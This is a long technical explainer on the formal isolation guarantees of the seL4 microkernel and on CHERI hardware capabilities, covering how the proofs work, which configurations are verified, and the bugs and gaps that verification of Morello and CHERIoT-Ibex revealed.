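Availability means that one component cannot interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, availability follows from the two access-control theorems. N cannot remove K's pages, delete K's capabilities or shrink K's supply of free memory, because each of these would change an object with K's label in a way that no rule allows. seL4 also has no common pool of kernel memory that N could exhaust.

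Access to the processor depends on how threads are scheduled. Under the fixed schedule that the confidentiality proof requires, N and K take turns in slices of set length. K gets its turn however busy N is, although that turn may start slightly late if the kernel is still finishing a call for N. With ordinary priority scheduling, a high-priority thread that never pauses can keep the others from running.

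The mixed-criticality (MCS) version of seL4 offers a more flexible solution. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processing. If the loop had absolute priority, the machine might lose network packets while it ran. MCS lets an Ethernet driver interrupt the loop but limits the driver to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10, so the driver uses at most 20% of the processor even if it misbehaves.

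The isolation theorems don't guarantee that N works correctly. An attacker who controls N can discard every incoming message, and the operator will see a blank screen.

### One careless capability

Now suppose an engineer gives K a capability to read *and write* the mailbox. K's code never writes there, so every test still passes. The system no longer respects the original policy, but it does respect a larger one that also contains Write authority from K to N. That larger policy is well-formed too, so the theorems still apply, with different results:

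| Guarantee | With the read-only capability | With the writable capability |
|---|---|---|
| N cannot gain authority over the keys | holds | holds |
| N cannot change the keys | holds | holds |
| N cannot take K's memory | holds | holds |
| N cannot learn the keys | holds | lost |

The policy now allows K $\rightsquigarrow$ N. When K runs and N observes, the noninterference condition applies only to pairs of states that agree on everything K may read, including the keys, so it gives no guarantee about two states with different keys.

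An attacker could take over K with a malformed message and make it copy the keys into the mailbox. With the read-only capability, the attacker could still take over K but would have no storage channel for getting the keys out. The mistake therefore makes the secrecy of the keys depend on all of K's code, when previously it did not depend on that code.

A more damaging mistake would be to leave N with a capability to K's thread, perhaps from debugging. N would then have Everything authority over K, so the policy would no longer be well-formed for N, and none of the theorems would limit what N could do. N could overwrite K's registers and control what K does.

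### What the theorems require of a system

The integrity theorem separates two components only if neither has write access to the other. The careless capability above lets K write to N's memory but doesn't let N write to K's, so K's integrity is protected and N's is not.

Confidentiality also requires K and N to be in separate domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs on a fixed schedule. Within a domain, the kernel picks threads by priority, so its scheduling decisions could reveal information about K to N. Separate domains prevent this, but time left unused by one domain cannot go to another.

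The proof by Murray and colleagues also requires that no component receive interrupts directly, so N has to keep checking the network card for new packets. The card must not write to memory on its own either. Components in different domains cannot pass capabilities to each other and may communicate only through shared memory and notifications. Within a domain, programs can use all the other kernel services, and a domain can contain a complete Linux system.

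### Establishing the starting state

Every theorem above assumes an initial state that already respects the policy, but the kernel does not start in such a state. At boot it gives the first user program authority over the whole machine, and that program has to create the components, distribute the capabilities and then destroy itself. A mistake during this setup could produce the writable mailbox even if the kernel worked perfectly.

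Developers can describe the intended arrangement in the capDL language. In the example, the description would list the threads, page tables and notification object, and record that K's entry for the mailbox permits only reading. Developers can compare the description with the policy before the machine runs. According to the seL4 Foundation, a verified initialiser reads the description at boot and provably sets up the system to match it. In releases from 2026, the capDL tools also support domain schedules.

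Many engineers use the Microkit, a framework in which they describe a system as a set of programs and channels instead of listing every page table by hand. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) uses automatic tools to verify the translation from these descriptions to capDL.

These steps connect the engineer's description to the running system. They would reproduce the writable mailbox if the description included it, so a person still has to judge whether the policy is right. The initialiser also relies on the kernel's boot code, which has no proof.

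### Which versions have which proofs

seL4 runs on many processors and has many optional features, and each proof covers particular configurations. The following table shows the position in late 2026. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements, and a dash means that no completed proof is listed.

| Configuration | C code correct | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correct | Verified initialiser |
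|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode or floating point | yes | – | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm, with both | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, except the fast path for messages | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | yes | – | – | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm, MCS | design only | – | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | yes, without the fast path | – | – | – | – |
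| Multicore kernel, any processor | – | – | – | – | – |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, reports the binary result for RISC-V on its page *The seL4 verification project*. The foundation's list of configurations does not include this result.

Only 32-bit Arm, an old architecture, has the full set of proofs. On ordinary x86 servers, seL4's C code is proved correct, but there are no isolation theorems.

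The newest security proof covers 64-bit Arm, the architecture of most phones. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality part in the second half of 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The 64-bit Arm configuration supports floating-point arithmetic and hypervisor mode, which lets a complete guest operating system run as a component. The 32-bit Arm and RISC-V configurations that already had security proofs support neither. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that these features added two new kinds of object to the security proofs, one holding the state of a guest's virtual processor and the other holding a thread's floating-point registers.

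The kernel loads the contents of these objects into physical registers, where they can remain after it switches to another thread. Suppose K uses floating-point registers while decrypting a message, and parts of a key are still there when N starts to run. The proof must then show that N cannot read these leftover values, as well as showing that K's memory is protected. The proof also cannot treat the copy in memory as the object's current value, since the registers may hold a newer one. Barry reports that this required new proof techniques.

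The functional correctness proof for MCS on RISC-V was also completed in 2026, ahead of the third quarter of 2027 scheduled in the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*. MCS changes large parts of the kernel, so the existing proofs did not carry over automatically. Proofcraft's next step is to port the proof to 64-bit Arm. Until someone extends the security proofs to MCS, a designer has to choose between MCS's flexible time budgets and a kernel with proved confidentiality.

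The largest gap in the proofs is the multicore kernel, because nearly all phones and servers have several cores. The proofs assume the kernel runs on a single core, since a second core could change the kernel's data halfway through a call. Developers have found defects in the multicore version even though it is mature.

Two projects aim to bring a verified seL4 to several cores. In the multikernel approach, each core runs its own copy of the kernel with its own share of the resources, and programs on different cores communicate through shared memory. The seL4 Foundation expects to finish verifying this design in the third quarter of 2028. Its *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) also describe an x86 prototype from the non-profit Riverside Research. The prototype keeps the kernel on one core and forwards calls to it from programs on the others. Its developers have only a preliminary idea of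 how to prove it correct.

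## How CHERI puts capabilities into hardware

seL4 separates components but does not protect a component from its own bugs. In the earlier example, the key store K could still overwrite its own keys if its code mishandled a message. CHERI also works inside a program. It limits the memory that each pointer can reach, so a mistake with a pointer to a message buffer cannot damage keys stored elsewhere.

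An ordinary pointer in C is a memory address. In *Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues show the danger with a short program that stores a variable x at the hexadecimal address 0x14 and a secret key, 4091, directly after it at 0x18. The program makes a pointer to x, moves it forward by one place and prints the value there. An ordinary processor will typically print 4091, because the address 0x18 doesn't indicate that the pointer was meant for x. Compilers can add checks in software, but these are often too slow, and there is too much C code in use to rewrite it all in a safer language.

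### What replaces the pointer

CHERI extends existing instruction sets, and researchers have applied it to MIPS, Arm and RISC-V. The details here follow the draft RISC-V standard by RISC-V International (2024), in which a 64-bit processor uses 128-bit capabilities as pointers. Half of the bits hold the address. The other half hold:

- the bounds, which are the lowest address the capability may access (the base) and the address just above the highest one (the top)
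- the permissions, such as reading, writing, executing, and loading or storing other capabilities
- the type, which is 0 for an ordinary capability and another number for a sealed one, explained below

Each capability also has a tag, a hidden bit that is 1 if the capability is valid. Every register and every aligned 16-byte block of memory has one tag. Tags have no addresses, so a program cannot write to them directly.

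A program can access $n$ bytes at address $a$ only through a capability with tag 1, type 0, the right permission and

$$base \le a \quad\text{and}\quad a + n \le top.$$

The processor applies the same kind of check to every instruction it fetches, because the register that points to the current instruction is a capability too.

When the machine starts, the hardware provides one or more root capabilities, which usually grant every permission over all of memory. Software derives all other capabilities from these. An instruction can produce a valid capability only from a valid one, and the new capability cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than the old one. This second rule is called monotonicity, and researchers have proved it for complete instruction sets.

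### A 64-byte buffer

Suppose a memory allocator, the code that hands out memory to the rest of a program, has a capability to the region from 0x10000 to 0x20000. The program asks for 64 bytes. The allocator copies its capability, changes the copy's address to 0x12000, and uses one instruction to set the bounds to 64 bytes and another to remove unneeded permissions. The program receives this:

| Field | Value |
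|---|---|
| Address | 0x12000 |
| Base | 0x12000 |
| Top | 0x12040 |
| Permissions | read, write |
| Type | 0 |
| Tag | 1 |

Suppose a loop runs one step too far and moves the address to 0x12040. The tag stays 1, because C programs often move a pointer just outside an array and back, and CHERI's designers wanted those programs to keep working. But when the loop tries to read a byte there, the check fails and the processor raises an exception. Control passes to the operating system, which normally stops the program. Reading 8 bytes from 0x1203C fails too, because only the first four bytes are within bounds.

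An attacker who controls the program might try to widen the capability by setting its bounds to 128 bytes. The instruction that sets the bounds then produces a capability with tag 0, and any read or write through it raises an exception. The attacker cannot add permissions either, because the instruction that changes them can only remove them.

The attacker might instead try to forge a capability by writing the exact 128 bits of the allocator's capability into memory as ordinary data. An ordinary write always sets the block's tag to 0, so the attacker can load the block as a capability but can't use it. The protection therefore doesn't depend on keeping those bits secret. Changing even one byte of a genuine capability in memory also clears its tag.

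An optional instruction can turn plain bytes back into a capability, which is useful when an operating system has moved memory to disk and back. The program must already have a valid capability with at least the same bounds and permissions, so it gains no new access.

### Why large objects need rounding

A full 64-bit address, base and top would take 192 bits before any permissions. An early CHERI design for MIPS did store them in full and needed 256 bits per capability. Newer designs compress the bounds in a way that resembles floating-point numbers. In simplified form,

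$$base = b \cdot 2^E, \qquad top = t \cdot 2^E,$$

where $b$ and $t$ have a limited number of significant bits and $E$ sets the size of the units. Small objects can use units of one byte, so their bounds are exact. Large objects need larger units.

CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, stores each bound in 9 bits, so an object can be at most 511 units long. An array of 100,000 bytes would need 782 units of 128 bytes, which is too many, so it uses 256-byte units. The allocator must round its length up to 391 units, or 100,096 bytes, and place its base at a multiple of 256. It must also leave the extra 96 bytes empty, because otherwise a program could read or write past the end of the array into another object without causing an exception.

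When the bounds cannot be exact, one instruction in the RISC-V draft rounds them and another clears the tag. Rounding never extends the bounds beyond those of the original capability.

The compressed format saves more space by taking the upper bits of the bounds from the address. If a program moved the address a long way, the same stored bits would describe a different region. The hardware detects this and clears the tag.

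### Sealing and jumps between compartments

A compartment is a part of a program confined to the memory and entry points its capabilities allow. Nienhuis and colleagues give the example of a web browser, whose JavaScript engine does not need the encryption keys for network connections. If the engine has no capability to the keys, an attacker who takes it over cannot read them.

The engine may still need to call the network code. With an ordinary executable capability to that code, the engine could jump into the middle of a function and skip the instructions that check its arguments. CHERI prevents this with sealed capabilities. A program can copy a sealed capability or pass it on, but cannot use it to access memory, and any change to it clears the tag. One kind, called a sentry (short for "sealed entry"), points to the start of a function. The jump instruction unseals the sentry as it enters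 the function, so the caller cannot start anywhere else.

When neither compartment trusts the other, calls go through a small piece of trusted code, often called a trampoline or switcher. A typical call works like this:

1. The engine puts its arguments in registers and jumps to the switcher through a sentry.
2. The switcher saves the engine's capabilities on a stack that neither compartment can access.
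3. It clears every register that does not hold an argument, gives the network code its own capabilities and jumps to it.
4. When the network code finishes, the switcher clears its leftover capabilities and restores the engine's.

The switcher needs to find the right stack for the current thread. The RISC-V draft provides a special register for this, which can hold a sealed capability. Any code can read the register, but only the switcher can unseal its contents. More privileged code, usually the kernel, updates the register when another thread starts to run.

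Compartments can also share data without giving each other full access to it. Suppose the engine shares a linked list that the network code should be able to read but not change. A read-only capability to the first element is not enough, because that element may contain a writable capability to the second. CHERI therefore has a "load mutable" permission. When a program loads an unsealed capability through one that lacks this permission, the hardware removes the write permission from the loaded capability. The whole list becomes read-only for the network code, and the engine does not have to copy it.

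### Stale capabilities

Monotonicity does not stop a program from using memory it has freed. Suppose the program returns its 64-byte buffer to the allocator but keeps a capability to it. If the allocator later assigns the same 64 bytes to hold a password, the program can read the password through the old capability.

The seL4 kernel revokes capabilities by following its record of which capability came from which. CHERI hardware keeps no such record, so software has to search for stale capabilities. The allocator puts freed memory in quarantine, where no new object can use it. The system then sweeps through the program's memory and registers and clears the tag of every capability that points into the quarantine. The allocator reuses the memory only after this sweep. The search is reliable because tags distinguish every valid capability from a number that happens to look like one.

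Sweeping after every freed object would be very slow, so the allocator waits until it has collected many of them. Until the sweep, an old capability still works, but it can reach only the freed object, not a new one. Some designs let the program keep running during a sweep. If the program tries to load a capability from an unswept page, the processor stops it and the operating system checks that page first.

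CHERIoT has extra hardware to invalidate capabilities to freed memory. When a program loads a capability from memory, the processor checks whether the allocator has freed the memory it points to and, if so, clears the capability's tag. A stale capability stored in memory therefore becomes useless as soon as the allocator marks the object as freed, although a sweep must still clear any stale capabilities before the object's memory can be reused.

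Revocation also covers only memory from the allocator, not variables on the stack. According to Watson and colleagues, in 2019 CheriBSD, the project's adapted version of the FreeBSD operating system, provided revocation for user programs but not for the kernel.

### Capabilities compared with page tables

| | Separate page tables | CHERI compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit of protection | a page, usually 4,096 bytes | one byte for small objects |
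| Crossing the boundary | enter the kernel, which changes page tables | jump through the switcher, with the same page tables |
| Must work correctly | the kernel and the page-table hardware | the capability hardware, the switcher, the allocator, and any other code with wide-ranging capabilities |

Crossing between CHERI compartments has less overhead than crossing between processes, which matters most for programs with many small parts. If a browser decoded each image in a separate process, every exchange with the decoder would involve the kernel. With CHERI, the decoder can be a compartment in the same process.

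Programs on CHERI must still trust the kernel. A normal kernel controls the page tables and has powerful capabilities of its own, so the barriers CHERI adds inside programs don't limit the kernel's power over them. Programs must also trust the allocator, because if it mistakenly gives two compartments capabilities to the same memory, the hardware will let both use it.

For CHERI to catch overflows in ordinary C code, the compiler has to set the right bounds for each variable. But confining a hostile compartment does not depend on how its code was compiled, because no sequence of instructions can create a capability that the compartment could not legitimately derive or receive.

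Capabilities work well with page tables. On a CHERI processor that has both, every memory access must pass the capability check and the page-table check. CHERI can also protect the kernel from the confused deputy problem. When a program asks the kernel to read a file into a buffer, the kernel can write through the program's own capability to that buffer instead of using its broader permission to write anywhere in the program's memory.

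### Morello and CHERIoT

Arm built Morello to test CHERI on a fast, modern processor. CheriBSD's documentation describes Morello as an extended version of the Neoverse N1, an existing Arm design, with several cores and a clock speed of over a gigahertz. Researchers can run a nearly complete desktop system on it. OSNews' *CheriBSD* reports that there are about 10,000 ready-made packages that use CHERI's memory protection, and a memory-safe version of the KDE desktop. Some parts of FreeBSD were still missing, including most optional modules, such as firewalls.

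Microsoft designed CHERIoT for microcontrollers, the small processors in devices such as sensors and locks, and released it as open source in February 2023. It comes with a new operating system that divides even a small device into compartments. Its addresses have only 32 bits, which leaves much less room for bounds and permissions than on Morello. Two processor designs implement it, and CHERIoT (2025) compares their range to that of Arm's microcontroller designs.

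### How many vulnerabilities CHERI would have stopped

The best-known estimate of how many vulnerabilities CHERI would stop comes from *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, by Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) of Microsoft's security response team. They assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, together with other protections, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds.

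They also ran CheriBSD in an emulator, looked for ways to attack it, and wrote exploits for both CheriBSD and a browser engine. CHERI was very good at stopping accesses outside an object's bounds, but weaker against the use of freed memory and against type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another.

Much of the benefit depends on revocation. Microsoft Security Response Center's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) estimated that bounds, combined with existing protections, would have prevented about 43% of the vulnerabilities reported in 2019. Adding revocation for heap memory, then still under development, would have raised this to almost 70%. These percentages may not be directly comparable with those in the 2020 analysis, because the 2022 article refers to vulnerabilities in general and the 2020 analysis only to memory-safety ones. If memory-safety vulnerabilities make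 up about 70% of all vulnerabilities, as Microsoft estimated for those it patched between 2006 and 2018, stopping two thirds of the memory-safety ones would prevent slightly less than half of all vulnerabilities.

These are judgements about old bugs, and they don't measure how often attackers would break into real CHERI devices. A "stopped" vulnerability may still crash the program, which is serious if the program controls a pump or a brake. Some overflows also stay within a single object. If a capability covers a whole record containing a 64-byte name followed by an administrator flag, a name that is too long can still change the flag. The compiler can set narrower bounds for individual fields, but this may break programs that deliberately move a pointer from one field to the next.

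### Costs in memory and speed

Some of the extra memory use comes directly from the capability format. One tag bit for every 128 bits of memory adds about 0.8%. Pointers double in size, so a linked-list element holding an 8-byte number and one pointer grows from 16 bytes to 32, including padding. An array of numbers or a photograph hardly grows. Rounding and quarantined memory take up more space.

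The bounds check need not add much delay, because the processor can do it while it calculates and translates the address. Because CHERI's pointers are larger, fewer of them fit in the processor's caches, so programs with many pointers wait for main memory more often. Sweeping for stale capabilities also takes time, especially in programs that allocate and free a lot of memory.

The slowdown therefore varies greatly between programs, and measurements on Morello reflect the design of one prototype as well as CHERI itself. The test setup also affects results, because CheriBSD's default kernel for Morello has debugging features switched on, and users need to boot a different kernel to turn them off.

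### Where CHERI stands in late 2026

The RISC-V standard is close to completion. Reviewers of an earlier draft asked for changes, including new binary codes for the instructions. The August 2026 draft, described in RISC-V International's *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* (2026), was still version 0.9.9, and a ratified standard would be version 1.0. Compiler support is at an early stage. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, added its first support for the draft's instructions in May 2026.

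The first CHERIoT chip is ICENI, from the British company SCI Semiconductor. Ferris and Povey (2025), in *Project Sunburst*, planned high-volume production for the first quarter of 2026, but in March a co-founder of SCI was still announcing the first batch from the factory, in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). By September the company had orders worth more than £2 million and had raised £5 million to increase production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, still described the chips as in development that November. Customers can evidently order them, but there is little sign yet of large-scale use. Developers can also try CHERIoT on the Sonata board, which uses a reprogrammable chip and cost about £330 in 2025.

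Other companies and projects are preparing CHERI products:

- OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project for security chips, is adding optional CHERIoT support to Earl Grey 2. The current Earl Grey chip ships in Chromebooks.
- Codasip, which licenses processor designs to chipmakers, is selling its low-end RISC-V business to concentrate on CHERI and other secure designs, as Cox (2026), in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*, reports.
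- The non-profit lowRISC has published an open-source 64-bit design that can run Linux, described in lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026).

Arm does not appear to have announced a commercial processor with CHERI. CheriBSD's July 2026 release still supports Morello, but some commercial software work has moved to RISC-V. Wind River had already adapted its VxWorks operating system, which runs in safety-critical equipment, to Morello. The company is now adapting VxWorks to CHERI on RISC-V under a contract from a British government programme, according to Oliver (2026) in *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance*.

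## What has been proved about CHERI and Arm Morello

Anyone who depends on a CHERI processor depends on claims at three levels, and each needs its own proof:

- **Instruction set:** its definition gives no program a way to obtain capabilities it should not have.
- **Code:** a given component, running on that instruction set, stays protected even if all the code around it is hostile.
- **Circuit:** the processor design does what the instruction set defines.

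Researchers have proved the central security property of Morello's instruction set and the protection of one example component on Morello. The circuit proofs so far cover much smaller processors.

### Monotonicity as a theorem

The rule that no instruction can widen a capability covers only single instructions, but an attacker can run billions of them, load more capabilities from memory and combine the results. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues therefore proved a property of whole runs, which they call reachable capability monotonicity, in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*.

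A capability is reachable in a state $s$ if the running software could get hold of it on its own from there. The set $Reach(s)$ is the smallest set that contains:

- the capabilities in ordinary registers, and those in privileged registers if the software can reach a capability that permits access to them
- every capability in memory that some reachable capability has permission to load
- every capability that software can legally derive from these, by narrowing, sealing, or unsealing with a suitable reachable capability

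If the processor starts in $s$, runs any sequence of instructions and ends in $s'$, then

$$Reach(s') \subseteq Reach(s).$$

The JavaScript engine in the previous section's browser has no capability to the encryption keys. Its memory may hold capabilities to other memory, which may hold further capabilities, and $Reach(s)$ includes them all. If none of them covers the keys, the engine cannot obtain one that does, even if an attacker chooses every instruction it runs.

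The theorem applies only until control passes to another compartment, which can happen in two ways. If the engine jumps through a sentry, the processor unseals the sentry, and the code that now runs may have capabilities the engine could not use. If the processor raises an exception, it loads the capability for the operating system's handler from a privileged register. In both cases, the reachable set is supposed to grow. (The theorem does cover jumps through a sentry whose unsealed version was already reachable, such as calls within one compartment.)

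When the engine runs again, the theorem applies anew to whatever state the other code left. If the switcher failed to clear a register holding a capability to the keys, that capability would count as reachable.

The theorem also requires that the mapping from virtual to physical addresses stay fixed. Capabilities contain virtual addresses, so a kernel could otherwise map the engine's addresses to the pages with the keys without changing any capability. No external debugger may be active, and the system must have disabled Morello's experimental instructions for setting tags directly.

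Arm's definition also leaves some results unspecified, for instance when one instruction loads two values into the same register. The proof assumes that any capability the hardware produces in such a case was already reachable. Chip designers have to follow a rule in Arm's specification that is meant to ensure this.

### From CHERI-MIPS to Morello

The first proof of this kind was for CHERI-MIPS, whose definition has only about 6,000 lines. In *Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture*, Nienhuis (2021) described every execution step in terms of nine abstract actions, one for each kind of memory access, capability manipulation and move between compartments. He proved which capabilities arbitrary code can obtain and which memory it can overwrite before it leaves its compartment. He used these results to prove that a simple arrangement isolates one component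 from the rest of the system.

That method required a note on every instruction's intended effect and a lot of supporting proof specific to MIPS. Morello's definition is about ten times as long as that of CHERI-MIPS and includes page tables, vector instructions and support for guest operating systems, which CHERI-MIPS lacks. Arm writes the definition in its own language, ASL. Software tools translated the 62,000 lines of ASL into 90,000 lines of Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, and then into 210,000 lines of Isabelle. A single instruction that loads a capability from an address near the current instruction depends on 7,300 lines of Sail, partly because it needs address translation.

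Bauereiss and colleagues made the proof manageable by ignoring most of what happens inside an instruction. They treated each one as a list of reads and writes to registers and memory, and required only four properties of it:

1. **Writing to a register.** The instruction must be able to derive any valid capability it writes from capabilities it already has available. Jumps between compartments and processor exceptions may also install the new compartment's capabilities.
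2. **Writing a capability to memory.** The same rule applies, with no exceptions.
3. **Using a privileged register.** The running code must have permission, except that the processor may read the handler's capability when it raises an exception.
4. **Reading or writing memory.** The instruction must have a valid capability with the right bounds and permissions, except when the processor looks up a page table.

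These properties don't refer to addition, vectors or the format of a capability, so the team could prove once, for any CHERI instruction set, that they imply monotonicity. The proof is by induction on the number of instructions. If each instruction writes only capabilities that were already reachable, the set of reachable capabilities cannot grow.

The team then had to prove the four properties for each of Morello's 409 instructions. The work was repetitive, and a tool generated about 37,000 lines of lemmas and proofs for Isabelle to check. Isabelle's automation handled most of them, but people had to help with about 100 functions. The team wrote another 8,600 lines by hand for Morello and 8,900 for the general theory and proof tools.

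Arm was still changing the design and sent a new version every week, but the team could usually rerun the tool without changing the manual parts. Two people completed the main proof in about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. Testing took another 17 person-months.

### Why rounding cannot widen a capability

The hardest function to verify was the one that narrows bounds. CHERI's compressed format may have to round the bounds of a large object outwards, which could push them past the original bounds.

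Suppose a capability covers addresses 25,600 to 153,600, both multiples of 256, and a program asks for the 100,000 bytes starting at 25,700. If the new bounds must be multiples of 256, the base rounds down to 25,600, which is the old base, so the program gains no access it didn't already have.

This always works because the function chooses the smallest unit that can describe a region containing the requested one. The original capability also contains the requested region, so its unit is at least as large. Its bounds are therefore multiples of the new unit, and rounding to such a multiple cannot move the new bounds outside the original ones. One lemma in this proof relies on results from CVC4, an automatic solver, that Isabelle did not recheck.

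### Errors in the definition, and trust in the translation

The work exposed three errors that would have violated monotonicity:

- When a program changed the lower bits of a capability's bounds, some of the top bits could change as well.
- A branch could modify a sealed capability, and the modified version could then reach an exception handler.
- An instruction that fills a block of memory with zeros lacked some capability checks, so software could have erased memory it had no right to write.

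According to the team's account on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Arm fixed all three before it sent the chip for manufacture. An error in the definition would have affected every chip built to it, and might have been impossible to repair later.

The proof is about the Isabelle version of the definition, and nobody has proved that the translation from ASL is faithful. ASL has no independent mathematical definition to compare it with. The team instead generated an emulator from the Sail version and ran it on Arm's compliance suite, which has more than 25,000 tests. They excluded tests of features that the definition does not fully model, and the emulator passed 98.1% of the rest, relative to Arm's own simulator. Bauereiss and colleagues attribute most of the differences to limitations of the ASL model and say that none affects monotonicity. The emulator and the Isabelle version could still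 disagree, because separate tools generated them from the Sail version.

### A known component among unknown code

A component's security also depends on its own code. For example, a component might have a private counter that must never decrease, and give other, possibly hostile programs a sentry for a function that adds one to the counter.

Monotonicity alone is not enough to prove that the counter is safe. Every call to the function crosses into another compartment, and the theorem applies only up to that crossing. The theorem also does not cover what the function does. The function might leave a writable capability to the counter in a register when it returns, and a hostile caller could then use it to set the counter to zero.

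Researchers can prove what the function does with a program logic, a set of rules for reasoning about given instructions. But as *Griotte* (2026) points out, such rules cannot be applied directly to a call into unknown code, because there are no instructions to reason about. *Cerise*, an earlier study of a simplified capability machine, fills the gap with a definition of what unknown code can do with each value it receives, known as a logical relation. In a simplified form, a value is safe to share if it is:

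- a plain number
- a capability to memory in which every location may hold any safe value, and never holds an unsafe one
- a sentry whose code preserves all the promised properties whenever it starts with only safe values in the registers

A general theorem shows that code that starts with only safe values cannot break any of those properties, whatever its instructions. The counter's designer therefore only has to examine the counter's own code and prove that everything it hands out is safe. The sentry is safe if the function adds one and clears its registers. A writable capability to the counter is unsafe because its holder could write zero, which is a safe value in general but would break the promise about the counter.

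*Morello-Cerise* (2025) extends this approach from a simplified machine to the full sequential Morello instruction set. It combines the logical relation with an existing method for reasoning about known machine code and with the earlier results about arbitrary Morello code. The resulting theorem covers one example of encapsulated code and holds whatever the surrounding untrusted code does. Unlike the monotonicity theorem, it still holds after control passes between compartments.

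The result shows that such proofs are possible for a real instruction set, but it doesn't cover every compartment on Morello. A browser developer who wanted the same guarantee for the network code would have to verify that code too, and it is probably far larger than the example. *Griotte* addresses another part of the problem by including the behaviour of the operating system's switcher, but for its own machine model, not Morello.

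### Proving the circuit of CHERIoT-Ibex

An instruction set definition describes instructions as running one at a time, but most processors overlap them to save time. CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor that implements CHERIoT, has three stages and can begin one instruction before finishing another. It also keeps extra copies of values derived from each capability's bounds, and the definition doesn't mention these copies. Mistakes in such optimisations can break CHERI's protection even if the instruction set has no flaws.

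Engineers write the processor's design in SystemVerilog, a hardware description language that other tools turn into a circuit. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, compared this design with the instruction set as follows:

1. A new compiler translates the Sail definition into a SystemVerilog module. Given the current registers and one instruction, the module calculates the correct next state.
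2. When an instruction leaves the execution stage, the expected results travel through the processor alongside it. The verification tool checks every change to the registers, and every request to memory, against them.
3. More proofs show that each instruction starts from the state in which the previous one ended, and that the processor always eventually reaches the next comparison.

Together, these steps imply that the processor sends the same sequence of reads and writes to memory as the definition prescribes, for as long as it runs, assuming both start in the same state. A verification tool proved the individual properties, but the argument that combines them is on paper.

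The tool mostly used k-induction. To prove that a property $P$ always holds, it shows that $P$ holds for the first $k$ clock cycles and that, for any successive states,

$$P(s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge P(s_k) \;\Longrightarrow\; P(s_{k+1}).$$

The tool may start from a state that the processor can never reach and report a failure there. An engineer then has to work out why the state is impossible, prove an invariant that rules it out, and run the tool again. This takes skilled work, but the resulting proof covers runs of any length, whereas many hardware proofs cover only a fixed number of cycles.

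An earlier project on another processor, CHERI-Flute, had no compiler from Sail, so its researchers translated the definition by hand. They covered only instructions that succeed, because an instruction can fail in more than a dozen ways and specifying them all would have taken too long.

### What the circuit proof exposed

The work on CHERIoT-Ibex revealed about 30 bugs, nearly all in the new CHERI features. Four of them broke monotonicity. One was in the bounds check for loads and stores. The circuit subtracted the access size from the capability's top and compared the address with the result. For a 4-byte access and a top of 0, the subtraction wrapped around to $2^{32} - 4$, so a program could access memory outside the capability's range.

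Another bug needed a particular sequence of events, which ordinary tests can easily miss. A program jumped outside its bounds, and a device interrupted the processor before memory returned an error. The processor then saved the program's current capability with the out-of-range address, without checking whether the compressed bounds still described the same region.

The design was still fairly immature, and Ploix and colleagues expect that intensive testing would have revealed some of the bugs. The number found is therefore a poor guide to how many a finished CHERI chip would have. The bugs do show that a sound instruction set is not enough, because even this small design contained four ways around its central rule.

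The proof also leaves some things out:

- It covers one configuration. Debug mode, errors on the memory bus and some control registers are outside it, and the team did not attempt complete proofs for multiplication and division.
- The configuration excludes the optional bit-manipulation instructions, in which another group found a bug.
- It assumes that memory responds within ten cycles and that any valid capability read from memory is well formed. A faulty device or another core could violate the second assumption.
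- The reference is a modified version of Microsoft's definition. The team is confident that it complies with RISC-V, but their theorem is about the modified version.
- The processor sometimes clears a tag that the definition would keep, so the team proved agreement with a slightly stricter definition. This makes some capabilities unusable but does not create any.

The comparison also ignores how long an operation takes, so this kind of proof cannot detect timing leaks. A separate project, VeriCHERI, found one in the same processor.

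### The larger CVA6-CHERI core

lowRISC is now applying the method to CVA6-CHERI, a core for its 64-bit CHERI-Mocha design. In this core, more instructions can be in progress at once, and their results wait in a table until the processor commits them. The full definition was too large for the tool to compare with every waiting result, so the team checks those results against a copy of the processor's own execution stage first.

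*COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) reports that by late March 2026 the team had proved that ordinary arithmetic instructions, instructions that manipulate capabilities in registers, and jumps write the correct results to the general registers. The team had not yet verified control registers, the program counter, memory, or exceptions, including those in jumps. The proof therefore did not yet cover loads and stores, where a processor has to enforce a capability's bounds.

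The team had found five bugs by then, including one that could give a capability the wrong bounds. Ploix and van der Maas eventually want to prove that all memory traffic agrees with the definition, as in CHERIoT-Ibex.

### What remains unproved for the Morello chip

Nobody has proved that Morello's circuit follows its instruction set. The team that proved monotonicity wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper that this would be extremely challenging and "beyond the current state of the art", and warned against reading their theorem as a claim that Morello is secure. Morello remains hard to verify even after the later proof for CHERIoT-Ibex, because Morello is adapted from a fast commercial processor, while CHERIoT-Ibex has a three-stage pipeline, no virtual memory and no cache of its own. Arm has applied related methods to processors much more complex than CHERIoT-Ibex, but those proofs covered only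 a limited number of cycles and left out exceptions and memory management.

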